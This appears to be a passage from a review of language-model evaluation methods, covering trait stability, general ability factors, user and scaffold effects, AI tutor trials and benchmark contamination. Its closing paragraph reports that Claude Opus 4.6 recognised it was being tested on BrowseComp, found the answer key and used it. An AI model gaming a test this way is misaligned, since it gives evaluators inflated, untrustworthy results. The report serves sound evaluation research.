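A trait can be stable even if behaviour varies, provided the variation is repeatable, as it was in the children Mischel and Shoda observed. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, both in neutral conditions and in 12 situations, such as being in a bar or losing a job. Scores changed very little over five repeats in neutral conditions, but the situations did change them, especially in the agent frameworks. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about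 2 points, on a scale with a maximum of 60, while AutoGen, a framework running the same model, lost nearly 20 points in several locations.

However, these scores come from the type of questionnaire that failed to predict behaviour in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments. The prompts also told the models to take the situation into account, so the changes may show only that the models followed this instruction.

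Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, found that models' scores varied more than people's across repeated tests, and that models answered reworded items inconsistently. The stable scores in PTCBench may therefore depend on keeping the questions the same.

Measures of cultural values have a similar problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evaluations of cultural alignment unreliable in the title of *Randomness, Not Representation*. Kocielnik and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models' self-reports are sensitive to prompt format. If a model seems to share one country's values in one format and another country's in a second, neither score is a good guide to how it will advise users.

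Traits might be easier to find inside a model than in its answers. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions, each pair to a single situation. One feature was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the unconscientious ones. After they reworded the sentences, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature wasn't just responding to particular words. The neuroticism feature was less robust to rewording, which cut the gap between its two counts from 274 to 151.

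Strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's advice in the expected directions in a separate set of situations. It also improved the model's performance on some social tasks and worsened it on others. This is good evidence that one internal feature can influence behaviour in many contexts, but it doesn't show that the feature's normal level is stable. To test that, researchers would have to measure the feature in some situations without changing it, then use those measurements to predict the model's behaviour in others.

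### How correlations produce a general factor

Abilities are easier to study in this way because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, an unobserved quantity that influences several scores.

Suppose researchers test many models on four benchmarks and find these correlations. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Maths | Science | Coding | Tool use |
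|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Science | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tool use | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The researchers first rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. In this example the best weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is the total of any row:

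1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0

One number per model therefore accounts for 3.0/4, or 75%, of the variance. The next component contrasts maths and science with coding and tool use. Its variance is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the total. Two more components, which contrast maths with science and coding with tool use, each account for 5%.

A common rule keeps only the components whose variance is above 1, since a weaker component explains less variance than a single benchmark contributes. By this rule, the example has one factor, even though its benchmarks clearly fall into two groups. Models can therefore have particular strengths even when an analysis finds one dominant factor.

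Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark. Its percentages are usually shares of the variance shared by the benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with percentages of the total variance.

### How many factors explain real scores

Several recent studies found a first factor about as large as the one in the example. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores of well-known models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed open models on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) include similar analyses.

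| Study | Data | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance |
| Kearns | Open models, 19 reasoning tasks | 72% of common variance |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% of variance |

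The studies agree much less about the number of factors. Zhu's statistical rule kept one, *Cost-Efficient Estimation* kept three and Kearns kept five. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues, using a more lenient rule, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025). The number of factors depends on the rule and on which benchmarks the researchers include, so none of these studies can establish how many abilities language models have.

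In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. None of the six fully captured how strongly the benchmarks were related.

The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most benchmark-specific factors barely changed, although the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, also rose. Training on instructions raised the factor for an instruction-following benchmark and lowered the one for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, though the MuSR estimate was less reliable. A developer's choices can therefore help one ability and harm another even when scores on all benchmarks tend to rise together.

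### Growth without a shared mechanism

A general factor doesn't have to come from a single mechanism. Suppose that scores on 12 benchmarks depend on 12 unrelated skills, and that every skill improves as developers build larger models. If size accounts for 70% of the variance on each benchmark, and the remaining 30% is independent, any two benchmarks will correlate 0.7. The first component's share will be

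(1 + 11 × 0.7) / 12 ≈ 73%

This share is about as large as those in the real studies, even though the 12 skills share only one trait, which is that they grow with size.

Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that general intelligence explains why scores on different tests correlate. Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test might instead draw on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind. Both practices could make scores rise together.

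Researchers can test part of this objection by removing the effect of size or release date from every score. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer removed the trend over time, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu did the same, and the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that the share may not have fallen.

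The remaining correlations are not close to zero, so size and date don't explain everything. But size and date are crude measures of how much developers have improved a model. Two models of the same size and age can differ greatly in the quality of their training data, and better data may improve many separate skills. The remaining correlations are therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism.

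Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has begun to break up as developers build more specialised models. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onward. But only four models in the later group had complete scores. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence that the general factor is breaking up.

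Someone who only wants to predict a score may not need to know why scores on different tasks rise together, as long as developers keep improving all skills at once. The cause matters when a model doesn't fit that pattern. If a company trains a small model almost entirely on programming, its excellent coding score could reflect a general mechanism that will also help with law or medicine, or a separate skill that won't.

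### Predicting a benchmark from the others

How much variance a factor explains in existing scores is only indirect evidence of how well it predicts new ones. Zhu tested prediction directly on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use. For each one, Zhu used some of the models to estimate how its scores relate to scores on the other 11 benchmarks in the set, then used that relationship to predict the remaining models' scores.

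A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the scores being predicted. Three factors explained 81% when Zhu used linear methods, but the simple average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The typical error with the average was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10. Such a prediction would usually distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but would be of little use for choosing between models only 3 points apart.

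Some of this success came from comparing old models with new ones. Release timing and size alone explained 46% of the variance. The average of the other benchmarks therefore removed about 58% of the squared error that timing and size left (1 − 0.23/0.54). A buyer comparing models from the same month should expect the average to explain closer to 58% of the variance than 77%.

The test was also fairly easy, because three of the four work-related benchmarks were always among the predictors. Good predictions might therefore reflect only the similarity between those benchmarks rather than a broader ability. Zhu says withholding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

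In a test that was harder in one respect, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on a withheld task and then predicted the highest 20%. Predictions improved when the statistical model treated an AI model's size as a cause of its ability rather than conflating the two. However, all the tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, so this still tested transfer between related tasks.

### Interactions beneath the general factor

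*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the studies that find a dominant general factor. It compares 12 models on six tasks, including programming, science problems and writing sonnets. It also compares ten reasoning strategies, such as answering directly or searching through several possible solutions, all using GPT-4.1 Nano. It runs every combination 30 times and divides up the variance in scores on individual items.

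Most of the variance came from how hard each item was, which systems did well on which benchmarks, and which systems did well on which items. Differences between repeated runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

The small figure for repeated runs understates the role of chance because it measures only whether one whole run went better than another. Luck that helps a system on one question and hurts it on the next seems to belong in the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the total variation in both comparisons. Even differences between whole runs can matter when systems are close. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs.

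Large interactions between systems and items are compatible with a large general factor, because the interactions are measured in single results and the general factor in benchmark scores. Suppose models average 60% on items scored right or wrong, so a single result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. General ability has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, or a variance of 0.01, and models' strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks have a variance of 0.005. General ability then accounts for only 0.01/0.24, or 4%, of the variance in single results. Over a long benchmark, the variation between items averages out, and general ability accounts for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or 67%, of the variance between models' scores.

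So a model's general ability can predict its average over a thousand problems well even when it is a poor guide to whether the model will solve a particular one. Using a model for a single repeated job is more like giving it one problem, because a weakness that affects every repetition won't average out.

Hardy and colleagues analyzed scores on whole benchmarks and found that 43% of the variance came from some benchmarks being harder than others. The kind of model, who submitted it, how they had trained it, and combinations of these factors accounted for about 27% by shifting scores on all the benchmarks together. Another 15% came from the same factors having different effects on different benchmarks, and the remaining 15% was unexplained. The general effects were therefore nearly twice as large as the benchmark-specific ones that the researchers could identify.

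Some of the interactions in ReasonBENCH may also be measurement error, because its scoring program could not read some answers, as happened in the studies of prompt wording. When Potamitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the program, average scores rose for every strategy.

### Withholding a whole family of tasks

For a decisive test of general ability, researchers would withhold an entire family of tasks, such as every benchmark that involves tools. They would choose models released within a few months of each other, calculate a general score for each from the remaining benchmarks, and publish predictions of the withheld results before running those tests. They would also need two separate sets of tasks from the withheld family to measure how much of the variation between models is repeatable.

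Suppose models' scores on two sets of tool-use tasks correlate 0.90, so about 90% of the variance in each is repeatable. If the general score predicts 85% of the variance, testing tool use separately adds little. If it predicts only 60%, it misses lasting differences between models that account for another 30%, and a company whose agents use tools should test them on such tasks directly.

On present evidence, the general score should predict results on the withheld tasks well when the models differ widely in strength, but less well when they are similar in strength or when a developer has trained one of them specially for those tasks.

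The same design would work for behaviour. Researchers could measure how often each model gives way to a user who disputes a fact, then use that rate to predict how often it will give way in separate conversations about moral dilemmas and code reviews. They should first check that each model's rate is stable across repeated conversations of the same kind. They should also control what comes before the disagreement, because in Kocielnik and colleagues' study a questionnaire earlier in the conversation changed how the models responded to disagreement.

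## Whether results carry over to other users, tools and settings

Most scores used to estimate a general ability factor come from models working alone in a scaffold the evaluator chose. A company that buys a model writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, and its staff or customers decide what to ask and whether to believe the answers.

### Changing the scaffold

Vishwarupe and colleagues varied only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) in their experiment with 180 transcripts. They compared a plain chatbot with versions given one of three sets of instructions. The first told the model to ask for missing details, the second to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the third to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how to check the answer. The questions were about medicine, law and technology.

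Each cell of the table shows a model's average score as a plain chatbot, then its score under the instructions meant to encourage that behaviour. Each average comes from 12 questions that left out important details.

| Behaviour, scored from 0 to 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing details | 0.25 → 0.67 | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Lets the user steer the process | 0.00 → 1.50 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
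| Helps the user check the answer | 0.42 → 2.00 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 1.25 → 0.50 |

In the last row, Llama led Claude by 0.83 points on helping users to check answers when both were plain chatbots, but trailed by 1.50 points under the checking instructions. Someone who tested only plain chatbots would have chosen the wrong model for a product with those instructions.

GPT-4o's results are odd because it hardly responded to any of the instructions, even a simple one to ask questions first. Yet the paper includes an illustrative conversation, from outside the experiment, in which GPT-4o follows the checking instructions and suggests a blood test to confirm its advice. Its flat scores might be due to the exact wording of the instructions or a fault in how they reached the model. Repeating the experiment with several wordings of each scaffold would help show which.

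Scaffolds can also change how capable a model appears. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the scores from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.) The higher score shows what the model can do with suitable software around it, but the lower one is the right figure for comparison with other models on the standard setup. A rival that scored 80% on the standard setup would be ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in that comparison, though its performance with a setup adapted to it would still be unknown.

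A 30-point gap is probably not typical, since the interaction between model and scaffold in Messing's Terminal-Bench analysis had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points.

### Changing the user

Some of the best evidence about users comes from a randomized study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about someone with a health problem. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

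| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming conditions than the people with models, with 1.76 times their odds of success. The two groups were about equally good at choosing an action.

In the conversation records, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The average loss was therefore about 26 percentage points before the participants answered, and at least another 34 when they decided what to write down.

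Incomplete descriptions help explain the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case in a benchmark the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The models Bean and colleagues tested also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same way, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

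The second loss arose because participants chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

But the scoring exaggerates this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a participant who copied every condition the model mentioned would have succeeded about 69% of the time. Choosing an action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that measure, people using models scored at least 12 points below the models alone, compared with 60 points for naming conditions.

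Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models' scores on related medical exam questions had little connection with how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but the simulation clearly overstated people's success rate.

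The study used models from 2024, and none of the participants was actually ill. A newer model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss. The second might persist if the model still leaves the user to choose among several possibilities.

### What makes a user benefit

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two reasons why people with AI advice do worse than they could: they may take too little of it, or they may fail to tell good advice from bad. Let *p*_H be the chance that the person is right alone and *p*_A the chance that the AI is right. H is the share of correct advice the person follows, and F is the share of incorrect advice the person follows. The person's accuracy with the AI is then

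*p*_H *p*_A + *p*_H (1 − *p*_A)(1 − F) + (1 − *p*_H) *p*_A H

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects bad advice, and where the person accepts good advice. Suppose a person working alone is right 40% of the time.

| How the person treats advice | With an AI that is right 90% of the time | With an AI that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% | 40% |
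| Follows half of it, good or bad | 65% | 45% |
| Follows all of it | 90% | 50% |
| Follows only good advice | 94% | 70% |

Good judgement adds only 4 points with the accurate AI, where nearly all the benefit comes from following it, but 20 points with the weaker AI. The same user can therefore be well suited to one model and badly suited to another, and testing the user with only one of them would not reveal this.

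Training may help people use a model, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have had less to gain than the students, but access to GPT-4 closed only 2 of the 18 percentage points between unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone.

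*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. The pair outperformed the human alone where the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Most of the experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, and results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to how well people will do with any particular chatbot.

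More recent studies have found cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams got 81.7% right, while the humans alone got just over a third and the best AI on each team got about three quarters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the model was weaker than the typical person, and that the weakest people gained the most. People who did well on the problems alone were only moderately likely to do well with AI, so the ranking of people changed.

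### Three trials of AI tutors

How well people perform with an AI is different from what they learn from it. Three randomized trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, produced very different results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. They set the objectives, had students work in pairs with Gemini, then led a discussion. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students as they practise on the Khan Academy website. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) studied access to an AI tutor in courses at a US university.

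| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 students aged 13 or over, in 12 schools | Students behind in mathematics, in 18 middle schools | Students of 30 instructors |
| Use of the tutor | Teacher-led, in pairs, about 15 hours | Available during practice, if the student chose to use it | Access as part of the course |
| Comparison | Standard lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Other sections of the same course |
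| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 in final grades |

The Tennessee trial is weak evidence about what AI tutoring can do, because the students received little of it. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were close to those expected from other research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. That comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that extra practice could explain the whole effect.

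The Sierra Leone trial also tested Gemini as part of a package that included tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson structure. Teachers said Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. The trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the tutoring itself, although teachers in both groups had the same training.

### Why the trials can't explain their own disagreement

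Chance could explain much of the gap between the first two results. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee effect. The university result lies far outside that interval.

Several other differences could have contributed:

- whether a teacher directed the use of the tutor or students had to seek it out
- how much the students already knew
- the quality of the teaching that the comparison group received
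- the students' age and country
- the software, and how readily it gave answers
- the length of the trial
- whether the outcome was a separate test or a course grade

Prior knowledge may explain why the effect was larger in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, the average gain was 0.258 standard deviations, and it rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of mathematics skill at the start. A student one standard deviation below average would therefore gain about 0.258 − 0.195 = 0.06, roughly the effect in Tennessee, where every student was in a remedial programme. The match is only suggestive, since a weak student in one country may know more than an average student in the other. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that weaker people gained most, but it measured how well people solved problems with the AI's help, which a weak student could do without learning much.

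Three trials yield only three average effects, and the list above contains at least seven possible causes, so many explanations fit the results perfectly. One is that teacher-led use is worth about 0.19 standard deviations more than optional use. Another is that the tutor helps more where ordinary lessons are weaker. Both account for the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, but teacher-led use in Tennessee should produce a large gain under the first explanation and little change under the second. One trial that changed only the teacher's role could remove some of this ambiguity, whereas ten more trials that differed in every respect would leave much of it in place.

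Some researchers have varied how students use AI within one setting. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided the harm. *Beyond Access* (2026) found a similar pattern in a university statistics course. Students who used AI with guidance had no consistent advantage during practice, but on the last quiz without help they scored 16 points higher than students who had used it without restrictions. The confidence interval, from −0.4 to 33 points, just includes zero.

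Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal took the same approach with schools in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. They tested the effect of stronger support for using Khan Academy in 83 schools in India, all of which had the software. These studies make it more plausible that differences in how the tools were used help explain the tutoring results, though they don't show how much of the gap those differences explain.

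### Good teaching and actual learning

Trials are slow, so a developer might prefer to have experts or language models judge whether a tutor teaches well. Google and Fab AI did this alongside their trial and found that 76.4% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, while 2.1% gave direct solutions. But Khanmigo also asks guiding questions, and most students in Tennessee rarely engaged with them.

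Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether language models can recognise teaching that leads to learning. They gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons from US primary schools and asked them to rate aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher corrected mistakes. They compared these ratings with those of trained human observers and with each teacher's value-added score, an estimate of how much more the teacher's students learned than expected.

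To measure agreement, Hardy and Kim took every pair of lessons and checked whether two sources put them in the same order. If there are no ties, the measure, Kendall's tau, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If a model and the value-added scores rank 40 of 100 pairs of teachers the same way and 60 the opposite way, tau is −0.20. Using that model to pick the better of two teachers would be less accurate than tossing a coin.

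The models agreed with one another more than with the human observers. Their ratings were often negatively related to student learning, and ratings closer to the observers' were no better matched to learning. Combining models often made the results worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only the lessons on which all the models agreed. A panel of judges can reduce errors that differ between judges, as in Messing's study, but these models shared many of their errors.

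Hardy and Kim attribute only 15% of the variation in error to the choice of model and prompt, and conclude that better choices won't reliably fix the problem. Some of their estimates are very uncertain, and the share for prompts alone could be anywhere from 0 to 58%. Value-added scores are also noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while the models saw part of a lesson. Noise would pull the correlations towards zero, but noise alone wouldn't make them consistently negative. A developer who relies on such ratings could therefore improve a tutor's score while making students learn less.

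### A trial across several sites

A better trial of AI tutors would randomize the conditions researchers can control and use sites that differ in the rest. For example, every classroom could use the same practice software, and researchers could randomly assign whether it has an AI tutor and whether sessions are teacher-led or optional. They would run the trial in schools with strong and weak ordinary teaching, and predict beforehand which schools should benefit more.

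Researchers can often change one component at a time. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), all three groups used the same app to prepare for a medical appointment and only the system prompt differed, so any reliable difference between the groups must come from the prompt.

Comparing types of school requires a much larger trial. The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classrooms, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.12. If researchers split those classrooms equally between two types of school, the standard error of the difference between the two effects would double to about 0.24. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need a standard error of 0.07, which would take about 11 times as many classrooms, or roughly 520, with 19,000 students. *Principles and Guidelines for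 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 880 classrooms.

Studying differences between students takes fewer classrooms than studying differences between schools, because each classroom contains both strong and weak students. The Sierra Leone trial had enough classrooms to detect the effect of prior skill. Researchers with a limited budget could therefore test moderators that vary within classrooms and treat findings about differences between schools as provisional.

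Even a large trial would not prove that a school's characteristics caused the difference, as with the school norms in the mindset study. With only two or three schools of each type, any peculiarity of one school could look like an effect of its type. Adding students in the same schools would not help, just as adding questions does not remove the error from using a single prompt.

Sites also need to record the same things. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a shared programme that would observe large panels of people using commercial systems and report comparable measures of usefulness and difficulty. They use "user entropy" to mean the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work, and they want evaluators to measure it instead of treating it as noise. These measurements would help explain why an AI tutor failed at one site,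 for instance because students never opened it. The programme would still need randomization to establish what the AI caused.

Researchers must also decide what to do when the developer updates the model. The guidelines recommend fixing the version, so that everyone in the trial receives the same treatment. Google and Fab AI let Gemini change from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro after six weeks, because an ordinary classroom would have received the update too. Their result is closer to what a school would experience, but it can't be attributed to either version alone.

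## How long evaluation results stay true

Many evaluation results become outdated soon after publication because the developer replaces the model that was tested. Google replaced one version of Gemini with another before the Sierra Leone trial had even finished. Results can also become outdated when a benchmark gets too easy to separate good models from better ones, when its questions enter training data, or when people start giving models different work.

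### New versions under an old name

Developers often change the weights behind a product without changing its name, so a score from March may be for a model that is no longer available under that name by November.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes results for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks, mostly in software, the March version had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November version 8.5 minutes. Anyone still relying on the March figure in November would have underestimated GPT-4's horizon by more than a third.

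But when METR later revised its tasks and retested both versions of the model, the apparent gain almost vanished, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily both times, so the gain may never have been real. A new version doesn't always make an old score wrong, but an evaluator has to run the same test on both versions to find out.

Models can't always be retested. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available to the public. It had also switched to new testing software. When it compared five models on the original tasks, two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. The same model weights can therefore get different scores when the evaluator changes its software.

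### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

As models improve, a benchmark's scores bunch near 100% and it stops measuring progress. This happened in little more than a year to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The intermediate scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

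| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, revised version) | 97.6% |

A benchmark is most useful when models get some problems right and others wrong. If the log-odds of success rose steadily from −2.94 (5%) at the launch to 3.71 (about 98%) in September 2026, the best score would have taken only about nine months to go from 10% to 90%. A model that solves 94% of such problems in the long run still has a 5% chance of solving all 48 that Epoch AI keeps private (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score wouldn't reliably distinguish it from a model that almost never fails.

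The test also changed during this period. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, because models were increasingly running out. Two months later it found faults in two problems and adjusted the scores of several models it had already tested. Those two problems are together worth only 4 percentage points, but the extra tokens may account for more of the rise.

Grok 4's score of 2% is an accurate record of its run, in which it solved one problem in 48 attempts, but it may understate what the model could do. Network and software errors affected eight of the attempts, and Epoch AI generally marked such attempts wrong. If Grok 4 had also solved those eight, it would have scored 19%.

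### Questions that enter training data

Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Training on similar questions can also teach a model the format, which may raise its score even if it has never seen the benchmark's own questions.

One check is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that 61-point drop could be due to memory of well-known vulnerabilities, but the new tasks could also be harder, and one model's scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

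An older model can help, if its developer trained it before either set of questions became public. Its scores show how much harder the new questions are for a model that has seen neither set. The estimate of contamination is then

(newer model on old questions − newer model on new questions) − (older model on old questions − older model on new questions)

Suppose the older model scores 40% on the old questions and 30% on the new ones, while the newer model scores 90% and 70%. The newer model's score drops 20 points and the older model's drops 10, so contamination accounts for an estimated 10 points of the newer model's drop. This assumes that both models' scores would have dropped by the same number of points without contamination, which becomes doubtful near the top or bottom of the scale.

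Some of the better evidence for recent models comes from comparing public test items with private ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated time horizons after removing the 34 tasks, out of 228, whose solutions are public. Most horizons changed by at most 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling from almost 12 hours to just over 7.

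METR doubts that contamination caused the fall, although contamination would produce one like it. Almost all of it came from a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in general. METR suspects that the fall mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon.

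Epoch AI could make a similar comparison because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to only some of its problems. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 10-point gap on the easier tiers has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit from access or a benefit of 20 points.

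Neither comparison used new questions matched to the old ones in difficulty. The comparisons show no strong sign of contamination in two tests whose makers keep most of the material private, but this may not hold for older benchmarks whose questions are all on the web.

### Looking up the answers during the test

A model with web access can also use published answers that were not in its training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can research obscure facts on the web. The questions were extremely specific and combined many constraints, and the model inferred that they came from a benchmark. It guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

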